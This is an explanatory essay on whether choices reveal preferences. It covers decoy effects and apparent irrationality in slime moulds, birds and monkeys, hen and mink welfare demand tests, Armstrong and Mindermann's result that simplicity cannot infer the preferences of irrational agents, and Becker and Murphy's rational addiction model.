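The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* also changes its choice between two foods when a worse one is added. It is a single cell with many nuclei that spreads out in a mat to look for food. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used it to test whether comparing options with each other depends on having a brain, because it has no neurons. They offered it 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in the light, which slime moulds avoid. According to Discover, it showed no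 preference between the two. When they added a patch of 1% oatmeal in the dark, it chose the 3% patch 80% of the time. Psychologists have used regret and overconfidence to explain similar choices in people, but these can hardly explain the slime mould's.

*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould, reports that it consistently picks the better of two options when they differ in only one respect, such as calories or light, so its choices aren't random. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which also choose without central control, are in some situations immune to decoys when looking for a new home.

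### Hungry starlings

An experimenter can tell a person what each option contains, but starlings have to find out by eating, which changes how hungry they are. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, asked whether such changes in hunger could explain why decoys affect animals' choices. Their starlings pecked coloured keys for food, with a gap of 60 seconds after each meal.

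| Option | Units of food | Wait | Food per second of waiting | Food per minute, including the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The wait for food strongly predicts what starlings choose, and the two decoys are equally bad if we count only that wait. But a bird that trains with the slow decoy eats much more over a morning than one that trains with the small decoy.

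The experimenters first replaced the decoys with free food, giving ten birds the amount each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they got less free food. Next, the experimenters trained 12 other birds with the decoys. Six of these received no correction for the difference in food, and they also tended to prefer the large option more strongly with the small decoy than with the slow one (p = 0.06). The other six got extra meals that evened out the difference, and their preferences showed no detectable change. Finally, the experimenters compared choices with and without a decoy on offer, among birds that had trained on the same diet, and again found no significant effect of the decoy.

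To explain why hunger should matter, Schuck-Paim and colleagues assume that each extra unit of food does less for a bird's fitness (its success in surviving and reproducing) the more food it already has. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is the square root of the bird's reserves, and ignore the wait. A hungry bird with reserves of 4 can get to 9 with the large option or 6 with the quick one:

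√9 − √6 = 3 − 2.45 = 0.55

A well-fed bird with reserves of 20 can get to 25 or 22:

√25 − √22 = 5 − 4.69 = 0.31

The large option gives both birds three more units, but those units add more to the hungry bird's fitness. If birds sample the worse option less often when doing so reduces their fitness more, the hungry bird will take the large option more often. With a standard formula for noisy choice, in which the odds of taking the better option are exp(3 × the difference in fitness), the hungry bird takes it 84% of the time and the well-fed bird 72%.

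One utility function over reserves therefore fits both birds, although no fixed values for the food options would. This differs from Maurice's defence, though it may look similar, because the experimenters could change hunger by itself and used the result to predict the decoys' effect. If the extra meals had made no difference, that would have counted against their explanation.

But the experiment used only six birds, so its failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The model is also not the only possible explanation of how hunger affects choice. Birds that had eaten more took longer to start pecking, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that these birds may have paid less attention to the options. If so, they may simply have made more mistakes. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* fits either explanation. It found cycles in monkeys'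 choices among foods after they had eaten their fill, when choosing the wrong food would make little difference to them and they had little reason to concentrate.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the same idea to another experiment on gray jays. Two groups of jays made 25 choices each under different conditions, then all chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three further in. The group that had seen only single raisins took more risks to get three. Those birds had stored about 25 raisins each and the others about 62, so they may just have needed the food more. The difference had looked like an effect of what the birds were used to.

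They don't claim that hunger explains every violation. It seems less likely to explain the jays' results in the table, since different birds did the three tests in different orders. Bateson (2002) found no violation of transitivity in starlings choosing between steady and variable amounts of food, but adding a third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over their second choice. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds learned about two options with the same 10-second delay, one in a context where it was the better option and the other in a context where it was the worse. When given a choice between the two, they chose the first 70% of the time. But they chose it only 20% of the time over an option with a 5-second delay, so the length of the delay mattered more than what they had learned to compare the option with.

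A similar dispute concerns capuchin monkeys. Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught them to use tokens to buy food from human traders. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* describes two of these traders. One showed a monkey one piece of apple and added a second piece half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece. The researchers concluded that capuchins, like people, judge outcomes against what they expected and dislike losses.

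Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2008 that the traders also differed in how long they made the monkeys wait, because taking a piece away delays handing over the rest. They ran their own experiments with monkeys and people, and argued that the delay could explain the original results without any aversion to losses. If they are right, the capuchins were choosing between getting apple now and getting it slightly later, and preferring to get it now doesn't violate the axioms.

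### When the best policy goes in a circle

Hunger can make an animal choose differently at different times. An animal may also have good reason to choose in a cycle even when its state stays the same. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that this can happen when the available options affect what the animal can expect later. An option it doesn't choose may still be useful as insurance against a run of bad luck. For example, a bird with a poor but reliable food source nearby might be able to risk a feeding site that it should otherwise avoid.

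McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion for an animal that simply gets as much food per minute as it can. We can see how this works with made-up numbers. Suppose a beetle gives a bird 7 units of energy and takes 4 minutes to eat, a snail gives 5 units and takes 2 minutes, and a berry gives 2 units and takes 1 minute. Berries are always available. Each time the bird is ready to eat, it has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a beetle and, separately, a 1 in 10 chance of finding a snail. If it finds nothing, it waits a minute and looks again. Now put the bird in three places, each with only two of these foods:

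- With beetles and snails, food is scarce, and even the best policy gets only about 0.83 units a minute. If the bird finds both at once, the beetle takes 2 minutes longer than the snail and gives 2 more units. That is 1 unit for each extra minute, which is more than the bird would get by moving on. It should eat the beetle.
- With snails and berries, the bird can average about 2.1 units a minute. A snail takes 1 minute longer than a berry and gives 3 more units, so the bird should eat the snail.
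- With beetles and berries, the bird could eat four berries in the time it takes to eat a beetle, and get 8 units instead of 7. It should eat the berry.

The bird therefore chooses beetle over snail, snail over berry and berry over beetle, and gets the most food possible in each place. A University of Bristol account of the 2014 paper gives the example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Whether a house is worth buying depends partly on how long the renovation will take and what else she could be doing in that time.

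The cycle depends on time having a different value in each place. If a minute were always worth 1.5 units, a beetle would be worth 7 − 4 × 1.5 = 1, a snail 2 and a berry 0.5, and the bird would rank snails first, beetles second and berries last. An experimenter could test this by letting the bird feed in the same surroundings all day and only occasionally offering it an unusual pair. If the bird understands that these offers don't change what it can expect from the rest of its day, the cycle should disappear. If the cycle persists, the bird may be following a rule that works in the wild but fails in the laboratory.

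### What selection favours and what the animal wants

Alex Kacelnik, one of the starling researchers, distinguished three meanings of "rational" in his essay *Meanings of rationality*. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a belief or action came from good reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent enough to maximise some utility function. Biologists mean that behaviour maximises inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of its relatives.

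Something can be rational in one of these senses but not the others. The bird with the beetles gets as much food as possible, so a biologist might call it rational, but an economist who recorded only what it ate would find a cycle in its choices. A slime mould that moves to the richer of two patches of oatmeal may count as rational to both the biologist and the economist without reasoning about anything. A person who uses contraception may reason well and choose consistently while having fewer children than they could.

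Contraception also shows why we can't assume that animals want fitness. Natural selection has shaped animals to want things such as food, warmth and sex, which led to more descendants where their ancestors lived. It has also shaped how they make decisions, including shortcuts that save time. An animal that reduces its own fitness may be failing to get what it wants, or may want something that no longer helps it reproduce.

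*Irrational choice and the value of information* describes a case where it is hard to tell which has happened. Starlings choose between two keys, and must wait for food after pecking either one. After one key, a signal shows straight away whether food is coming. After the other, the signal leaves them uncertain until the wait ends. Starlings prefer the informative key even when it gives them less food. They seem to know the odds, because when given a direct choice between the signals, they took the one that always led to food over the uncertain ones more than 80% of the time, and the one that never led to food only about 5% of the time.

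The paper's explanation is that information is usually worth having in the wild. A bird that learns early that it won't catch its prey can leave and look for something else. In the experiment it has to wait anyway, so the information is useless. This may well be why starlings behave as they do, but it leaves open what they want. They may like knowing what is coming, and be giving up food for something they value. Or they may want only food, and be making a mistake because their decision procedure treats informative signals as useful. Natural selection could have produced either kind of starling, since seeking information in the wild would usually get both kinds more food.

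### What will a hen pay?

People who look after animals often need to know how much an animal wants something, as well as which of two things it prefers. A hen may prefer a floor with litter to a bare wire one and still not mind much about going without litter. A hen's first choice can also be a poor guide to what she will prefer later. In the 1970s the zoologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens from battery cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run after some experience of it.

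In 1983 Dawkins proposed borrowing an idea from economics. When prices rise, people cut back sharply on luxuries but keep buying necessities, even if it means spending more. With animals, an experimenter can use work in place of price, making an animal peck a key, press a lever or push a heavy door to get something, and then increase the work required to see what the animal gives up.

Suppose a hen must peck once for each visit to food or litter, and she visits each 20 times a day. When each visit takes ten pecks, she still visits food 18 times but litter only once. Her daily pecks for food have risen from 20 to 180, while her pecks for litter have fallen from 20 to 10. Economists would call her demand for food inelastic and her demand for litter elastic. On Dawkins's proposal, we should worry more about a hen without food than one without litter. This is unsurprising, but the method becomes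 useful when we don't already know how much something matters to the hen and can use food as a standard of comparison.

In 2001, Georgia Mason and colleagues let farmed mink push through weighted doors to reach a pool of water, a raised platform, toys and other things that fur farms didn't usually provide. The mink pushed through heavier doors for the pool than for anything else. When the researchers locked them out of it, their levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose about as much as when they had no food. The cortisol measurements are evidence about the mink that doesn't come from their choices.

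How hard an animal will work for something depends heavily on how the experiment is designed. A hen that gets free litter in the evening has less reason to work for it in the morning. If each visit takes more effort, she may make fewer visits but stay longer, so counting visits would underestimate how much she cares. Hens naturally peck for food, but pecking may be an unnatural way for them to get access to a nest, so some researchers have used heavy doors instead. A hen will also push harder to reach a nest as the time to lay approaches. A test at the wrong time of day would suggest that she hardly wants one, for much the same reason that Schuck-Paim and colleagues' starlings chose differently after a large morning meal.

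Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only the animal's willingness to trade one thing for another. If a mink will lift at most 1 kg to reach a pool and at most 250 g to reach a toy, it doesn't follow that the pool is worth four times as much to the mink, because lifting 1 kg may be more than four times as unpleasant as lifting 250 g. We also can't use the weights two mink lift to compare how much they value the pool, since one may be stronger or less easily discouraged.

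Animals will also work for things that harm them. Rats press levers for cocaine, and an animal that has never been ill from a food has no reason to avoid it. Welfare scientists therefore look at health and signs of stress as well as demand. If a hen works hard for something that makes her ill, they still have to decide whether she wants it despite the illness or hasn't connected the two. Letting her learn its effects might settle the question, but some harms appear too late for a hen to learn from them.

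## Can observation and Occam's razor reveal what an irrational agent wants?

Someone offers Ruth the last slice of cake at a party, and she refuses it. She may dislike cake, she may be trying to lose weight, or she may love cake but be too shy to take the last slice. An observer could try to find out which by watching what she does when she is alone with a cake, or when there is plenty left. If several explanations still fit, the observer could choose the simplest, following Occam's razor.

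In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this procedure can fail however much the observer sees. They assume that the observer already knows Ruth's whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Amin and Singh's experimenter could work out an agent's rewards by moving the walls of its maze, but only because the agent always took the best route. If Ruth may be irrational, watching her in new surroundings doesn't show whether she is pursuing an odd goal well or an ordinary goal badly.

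### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann would describe Ruth as a pair (p, R), where p is her planner and R is her reward function, with values from −1 to 1. A pair fits her policy π if the planner turns the reward function into that policy:

p(R) = π

Ruth's refusal fits a dislike of cake combined with a sensible planner, but it also fits a love of cake combined with a shy planner. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, including one on which Ruth wants only cake. So even complete knowledge of her policy rules out no reward function. It also rules out very few planners, because any planner that can produce π from some reward function remains possible.

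We can see the same difficulty in terms of probability. To learn from Ruth's behaviour, the observer needs to know how likely someone with a given reward function would be to behave like that:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. Ruth's refusal is good evidence that she dislikes cake if shy planners are rare, but weak evidence if they are common, because then a cake lover may well refuse it too. Without some assumption about P(p), the formula gives no answer. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison works only if what Ruth wants isn't already one of the facts about her, and some of their critics think it is.

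### How much harm could a wrong guess do?

Suppose an assistant acts on Ruth's behalf without knowing her reward function. The regret of the assistant's policy is the difference between the best total reward available and the total that the policy is expected to get. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If σ is the assistant's policy, then

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

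Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function on which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst behaviour possible for any assistant on any reward function.

The factor of a half arises because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose getting cake is worth 1 to Ruth and going without is worth −1, or the other way round. Giving her a slice causes no regret in the first case and a regret of 2 in the second. If half a slice is worth 0 in both cases, giving her that causes a regret of 1 either way. Whatever we give her, the two regrets add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. The general proof applies the same reasoning to the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies.

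The theorem is about the worst case. An assistant who was 99% sure that Ruth disliked cake could withhold it with an expected regret of only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The bound is therefore alarming only if the assistant has no grounds for thinking some reward functions more likely than others. There are many "no free lunch" theorems of this kind in computer science, which show that no method does well on every conceivable problem. Computer scientists usually get around them by assuming that simple answers are more likely than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this assumption doesn't solve the problem here.

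### Three explanations that fit anyone

They start with three explanations that fit any policy, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for eating | Why Ruth refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Refusing has the higher reward |
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She would refuse with any rewards |
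| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Refusing has the lower reward |

The greedy pair is the wrapper that turned the stamp collector into a maximiser. An assistant who believed it would never correct Ruth, because it implies that she wants whatever she does, even when she leaves her keys at home. An assistant who believed in the indifferent planner would think that she wanted nothing, and that force-feeding her cake was as good as leaving her alone. The anti-greedy pair implies that everything she does is the worst thing she could have done, so an assistant who believed it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do, and might make her eat the cake.

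### Why simplicity doesn't rule them out

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that generates it. An observer with a simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit.

No pair that fits Ruth can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy, since anyone who has the pair can generate the policy by running p on R. And the degenerate pairs can't be much longer than that program, because a few extra instructions turn the policy into any of them. For some small constants c and d,

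K(any pair that fits) ≥ K(π) − c

K(a degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + d

If Ruth's policy takes a billion bits to describe and both constants are 100, each degenerate pair is within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation.

There is also a fourth pair to worry about. Suppose the observer has somehow found the right planner and reward function. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

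−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the pair (−p, −R) fits Ruth's behaviour exactly as well as the right one, although it reverses everything she wants. If she in fact dislikes cake and sensibly refuses it, on the reversed explanation she longs for cake and skilfully avoids it. If she sometimes forgets her umbrella, then on the reversed explanation she wants to get wet and usually fails, and the forgetting counts as a rare success. Producing the reversed pair takes two minus signs at most. It may take no extra bits at all, if we can write "lowest" for "highest" in the planner and swap the signs in the reward function.

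I think reversal is the stronger of the two results. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 200 bits means odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1, so an explanation within 200 bits of the shortest can still be far less probable than the shortest. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate Ruth's policy, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would reject them decisively. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that sensible pairs are longer than degenerate ones.

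### Are sensible explanations longer?

They offer this as a conjecture and argue for it informally. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. A precise definition of "reasonable" would nearly solve the problem.

They first point out how much detail a reasonable pair contains. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. To describe someone's planner, we would have to know how much anchoring distorts each of her bids, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair determines the regret of her behaviour in every situation. The greedy pair contains none of this information because it makes her regret zero everywhere.

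But much of this detail is already in her policy, which includes how her bids change with the digits. The policy doesn't include the judgement that these changes are mistakes, but that judgement could be quite short, such as "irrelevant numbers shouldn't affect what you pay". The conjecture is true only if a reasonable pair depends on a great many judgements that no short rule could generate from the policy.

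Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements vary a lot. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries that often leads people to violate the independence axiom. The respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also judge their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. A decomposition of Ruth's policy would therefore also contain information about whoever made it. This variation is good evidence that the judgements need some extra bits, though nobody has counted how many.

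Their remaining argument is that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. This is weaker evidence, because physicists haven't found a complete set of laws for the universe either, and many of them still expect the laws to be simple.

Chess shows more clearly how Occam's razor could go wrong. Suppose a beginner chooses her moves by looking two moves ahead and counting the pieces. The shortest explanation is probably that she wants to be ahead on pieces in two moves' time, values checkmate above any number of pieces, and always picks the best move for these goals. We would rather say that she wants to win and counts pieces because she can't see any further. This explanation predicts the same moves, but it is longer because it adds a wish to win. An assistant who believed the shorter explanation would help her capture pieces even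 when doing so lost her the game.

If the observer also knew that Ruth groans whenever she loses a game with more pieces left than her opponent, the shorter explanation would need extra bits to account for the groan. A wish to win would explain the groan, the books she reads about endgames and her choice of opponents. Her full policy includes all such behaviour, so attributing wants to her may save far more bits when describing her whole policy than when describing only her chess moves. It is an open question whether this saves enough to make a sensible pair the shortest.

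Scientists also use Occam's razor to choose between theories that fit the same data, but the problem is worse for preferences. Armstrong explains why in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, using a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but that does no harm, because a physicist who believed in the angels would make all the same predictions. Two accounts of what someone wants can also agree in every prediction, yet lead to very different results if an AI system acts on them. A commenter on the post gave the example of a man who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One system might conclude that he would rather not drink coffee and does so by mistake, while another might conclude that he wants heroin, because he would enjoy it if he tried it, and that his mistake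 is not taking any.

### Languages, speed and the reviewers

The length of a program depends on the language. Occam's razor would succeed at once in a language designed to represent the reasonable pair by the single digit 0 and every other pair by a very long string. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations take little code, including running a planner on a reward function, choosing the action with the highest reward and reversing a sign. They call a language c-reasonable if turning any pair into its reverse or into one of the degenerate pairs adds at most c bits. These operations need only a few lines in an ordinary programming language, so c should be small, but Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition to judge how small it has to be.

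NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, published three anonymous reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer noted that the draft set no upper limit on its constant, and that the number of pairs it counted as among the simplest grew exponentially with that constant. With a large enough constant, being among the simplest would mean very little. The reviewer also found no justification for assuming that a reasonable pair is complex even when the policy is known, and pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound. After Armstrong and Mindermann replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the bound.

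Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without running any experiments on them. The reviewer added that existing methods don't guarantee finding the true reward function but still perform about as well as the people they learn from. This is a fair description of systems that copy a skilled person, but performing about as well as Ruth isn't enough for an assistant whose job is to stop her from making mistakes.

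Penalising slow programs would not reliably exclude the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner looks up the reward of every available action, and each lookup runs Ruth's whole policy again, so 30 actions take 30 runs where one would do. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two penalties in an appendix. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, 30 runs add only about 5 bits. If it is the running time itself, the greedy pair's penalty could be very large, but the indifferent pair's would barely increase because its planner runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the greedy planner can avoid the repeated runs if it can read the reward function's code, because it can then recognise the wrapper, extract the policy and run it once.

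Limiting only the length of the reward function would favour the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero. Limiting only the length of the planner would favour the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally long would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

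Machine-learning systems usually use regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity while fitting a model to data, rather than searching for the shortest program. In an introduction to Armstrong's forum post on an early version of the theorem, Rohin Shah warns that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation, though he takes it as a sign that regularisation would fail too.

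### Looking inside

So far the observer has known only what Ruth does. Perhaps studying her brain would show which planner she has.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money and is going by the odds, calling is the right move. It is also right if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call is therefore consistent with two exactly opposite goals.

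If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code seems to show what she wants, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so a neuroscientist would need some other reason to call one pattern of activity an estimate and another a wish.

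We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls only when she has the better hand, most of us would conclude that she wants money. This conclusion depends on assuming that she acts sensibly when she knows the facts. Without that assumption, a planner that makes her defeat her own purpose whenever she knows Bob's cards would fit her behaviour just as well.

Armstrong's forum post describes an agent so simple that we know its whole algorithm. It presses the left-hand button until someone presses a third button, X, then presses the right-hand one until someone presses X again, and so on. We could say that it wants to press the left-hand button and that pressing X overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. Or we could say that it wants to press the right-hand one and that pressing X frees it from some constraint. Or X may simply change which button it enjoys pressing.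 All three accounts fit the algorithm, so knowing the algorithm doesn't tell us which button the agent wants to press.

A commenter replied that we could find out more about a living creature, such as whether pressing X reduces its evolutionary fitness, which would suggest that X damages it. This would help, but we would be assuming that damage explains a loss of fitness better than liberation does, even though contraception also reduces fitness.

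An observer who makes a fairly modest assumption can still learn a lot from evidence about the brain. For example, the observer might assume that fear often stops people from getting what they want. A brain scan showing that Ruth's refusal of the cake began in the same circuits as her fear of strangers would then support the view that she was shy. In a comment on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem. He guessed that Armstrong would say it wouldn't, unless we also had a function that took the brain model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

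### Preference as a stance

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the agent. Dennett's intentional stance is also an interpretation, but its purpose is to predict what something will do. Armstrong's preference stance is for working out what someone wants so that we can give it to them. An interpretation that predicts Ruth's behaviour well may not tell us which of her actions to help with.

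In everyday life, predicting people and working out what they want seem to go together, since we often predict people better by thinking about what they want and where they are likely to go wrong. Armstrong explains this by supposing that evolution gave us machinery for empathy, which models other people on ourselves. Using it takes us little effort, so its results seem natural and obvious to us, but they would be complicated for a system without that machinery. He compares this to explaining lightning by saying "Thor is angry", which seems simple to people but is much more complex than the equations of electromagnetism. In his view, an AI system with every video feed in the world could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are always fully rational, and it wouldn't be wrong.

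A human brain may be something like a programming language in which reasonable pairs are short. Occam's razor might then work quite well for one person trying to understand another, even if it failed for a machine that started with an ordinary programming language. Because people's brains are largely alike, this would also explain why their judgements about each other often agree.

Armstrong was replying to a forum user, Veedrac, who had objected that the theorem concerns mathematical functions, not physical people. Perhaps simplicity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), Veedrac argued, but it might still distinguish a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who skilfully fails to achieve bad ones. In the discussion that followed, a critic compared preference to temperature. We can represent temperature by numbers that rise as things get hotter or by numbers that fall, and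 neither choice is simpler, but that doesn't mean we get to decide which of two cups is hotter. In the same way, the critic argued, people objectively like some things more than others, and a function such as R is just one way of representing this. Armstrong answered that an outside observer wouldn't find any specific preferences in us, but this didn't bother him, because he thought it was enough that we can define our preferences using our own empathy and reflection.

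The comparison with temperature works well for the reversed pair. If Ruth's planner always seeks low numbers, we can naturally read a low number as something she wants, and then (p, R) and (−p, −R) describe the same person in different notation. The danger comes from giving −R alone to a machine that seeks high numbers. The comparison helps less with the coffee and the heroin. Both accounts describe a man who seeks what he wants, but they differ on which of his actions are lapses. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about which actions are lapses still has to explain how to find it.

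### How many assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that we can know what people want. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, so they must be using assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as the paper calls them, are about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong's 2020 post gives some examples: that people are at least weakly rational, that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, and that people often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen before.

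Asking Ruth cannot by itself show what she wants, because her answer is part of her policy, and every pair that fits her policy already predicts it. If she says "I'd love some, but I mustn't", the greedy pair assigns those words a reward of 1, as it would a polite lie. An observer can treat her words as evidence of her preferences only by assuming that she is often sincere and knows what she wants.

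One commenter on Armstrong's earlier post thought that very few assumptions would be needed. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich. Any reward function on which he or she would rather have been stabbed is obviously wrong, the commenter argued, so this one example rules out most of the degenerate explanations. The commenter suggested that a list of such examples, together with ordinary machine learning, might be enough. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad explanation is easy to exclude, but he worried that a huge number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that someone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would really be writing the reward function by hand. Another participant asked how we would know when we had enough assumptions, or that all of them were true.

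Armstrong's 2020 post describes how each side could turn out to be right. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples teach an algorithm roughly what a preference is. It can then learn from psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want, because it can distinguish sincere statements from jokes and lies. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too tangled together in the brain for a few examples to separate them. He thinks anchoring, for instance, is formally more like a taste than like other biases such as hindsight bias. The algorithm would then do well on cases like its examples and go badly wrong elsewhere. It would treat psychology papers as more human behaviour to predict, and could predict them perfectly without learning which of their claims are true.

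Which case we are in is partly an empirical question. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) tests whether a neural network trained to imitate a person's planner can be used to infer their reward function.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem about simplicity. He imagined an easy version of the problem, in which we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this version is far from solved. We can't use the table to check an answer, because a model that matched it perfectly would only tell us how to imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, we need to know which parts of their behaviour to discard.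 Christiano considers the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines everything a machine would do differently from the person it learned from, though researchers tend to treat the model as a detail to add at the end.

He also doesn't expect better science to supply that model automatically. If we ask what the human brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what we wanted to know. Cognitive scientists might also tell us that the question was badly defined.

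Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people behave almost rationally. If someone is driving somewhere, an observer can assume she wants to arrive safely and quickly, treat her wobbles in the lane as random error, and build a car that steers better than she does. He doubts this would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have consequences far outside any simple task.

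## What is wrong with treating mistakes as strange preferences?

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic. The man mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it. His desire and his belief easily explain why he drinks it. But Williams thought it would be odd to say that the man had a reason to drink it, even though the man thought he did.

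An observer who took every choice at face value would conclude that the man likes petrol and tonic. Defenders of revealed preference can avoid this conclusion, as they could with Sam's wasabi, by saying that he chose what he believed was gin. A more serious view is that, given what someone believed and could do, whatever they chose was what they most preferred, however self-destructive it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't refute this no-mistakes view, so we have to ask what it explains and what goes wrong if we act on it.

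### Explaining choices without mistakes

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that differences in taste make poor explanations. Saying that a man drinks more than his neighbour because he likes drink more explains very little, since we could say something similar whatever he did. They proposed assuming that tastes are stable and much the same for everyone, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and past experience. For example, someone who has listened to a lot of music may get more out of the next concert because practice has made them a better listener, although their underlying tastes have not changed.

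In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that this approach works even for addiction, which looks like a hard case. In their model, which they called rational addiction, the enjoyment someone gets from a drug depends on how much they take now and on a stock built up by past use, which shrinks if they stop. If the drug is harmful, a larger stock makes life worse overall but makes the next dose more valuable. The user knows all this and plans ahead.

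As an example, the table gives made-up utilities for one year. A year of drinking creates or maintains a habit, and a sober year ends it. Each year counts 0.8 times as much as the year before.

| | Sober year | Drinking year |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 10 | 12 |
| Habit | −20 | 6 |
| No habit, recently bereaved | −10 | 10 |

For someone without a habit, staying sober for good is worth 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. Drinking for good is worth only 12 + 0.8 × 30 = 36, because every year after the first is worth 6, so he won't start. Someone with a habit gets 30 by continuing to drink and −20 + 0.8 × 50 = 20 by stopping, so he keeps drinking. Suppose someone without a habit has just lost his wife. Drinking is worth 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 to him, and staying sober is worth −10 + 0.8 × 50 = 30. He starts to drink, knowing that he won't stop. Two neighbours with the same utility function can therefore end up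 as a teetotaller and an alcoholic because one of them had a bad year.

The model also predicts that people will respond to prices before they have to pay them. Suppose the government announces a tax that will take 3 from the value of every drinking year, starting next year. Anyone with a habit will then do better to quit, so having a habit next year is worth 20 instead of 30. For the widower, drinking this year is now worth 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, less than the 30 he gets by staying sober. He doesn't start, even though the price of drink hasn't changed yet.

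In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested the model on cigarette sales in American states. Smoking was lower when future prices were higher, as the model predicts, and a lasting price rise reduced it almost twice as much in the long run as in the short run. But their estimates implied that smokers discounted the future at an implausibly high rate. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found better evidence by looking at cigarette taxes that states had passed but not yet imposed. People cut down before the taxes took effect.

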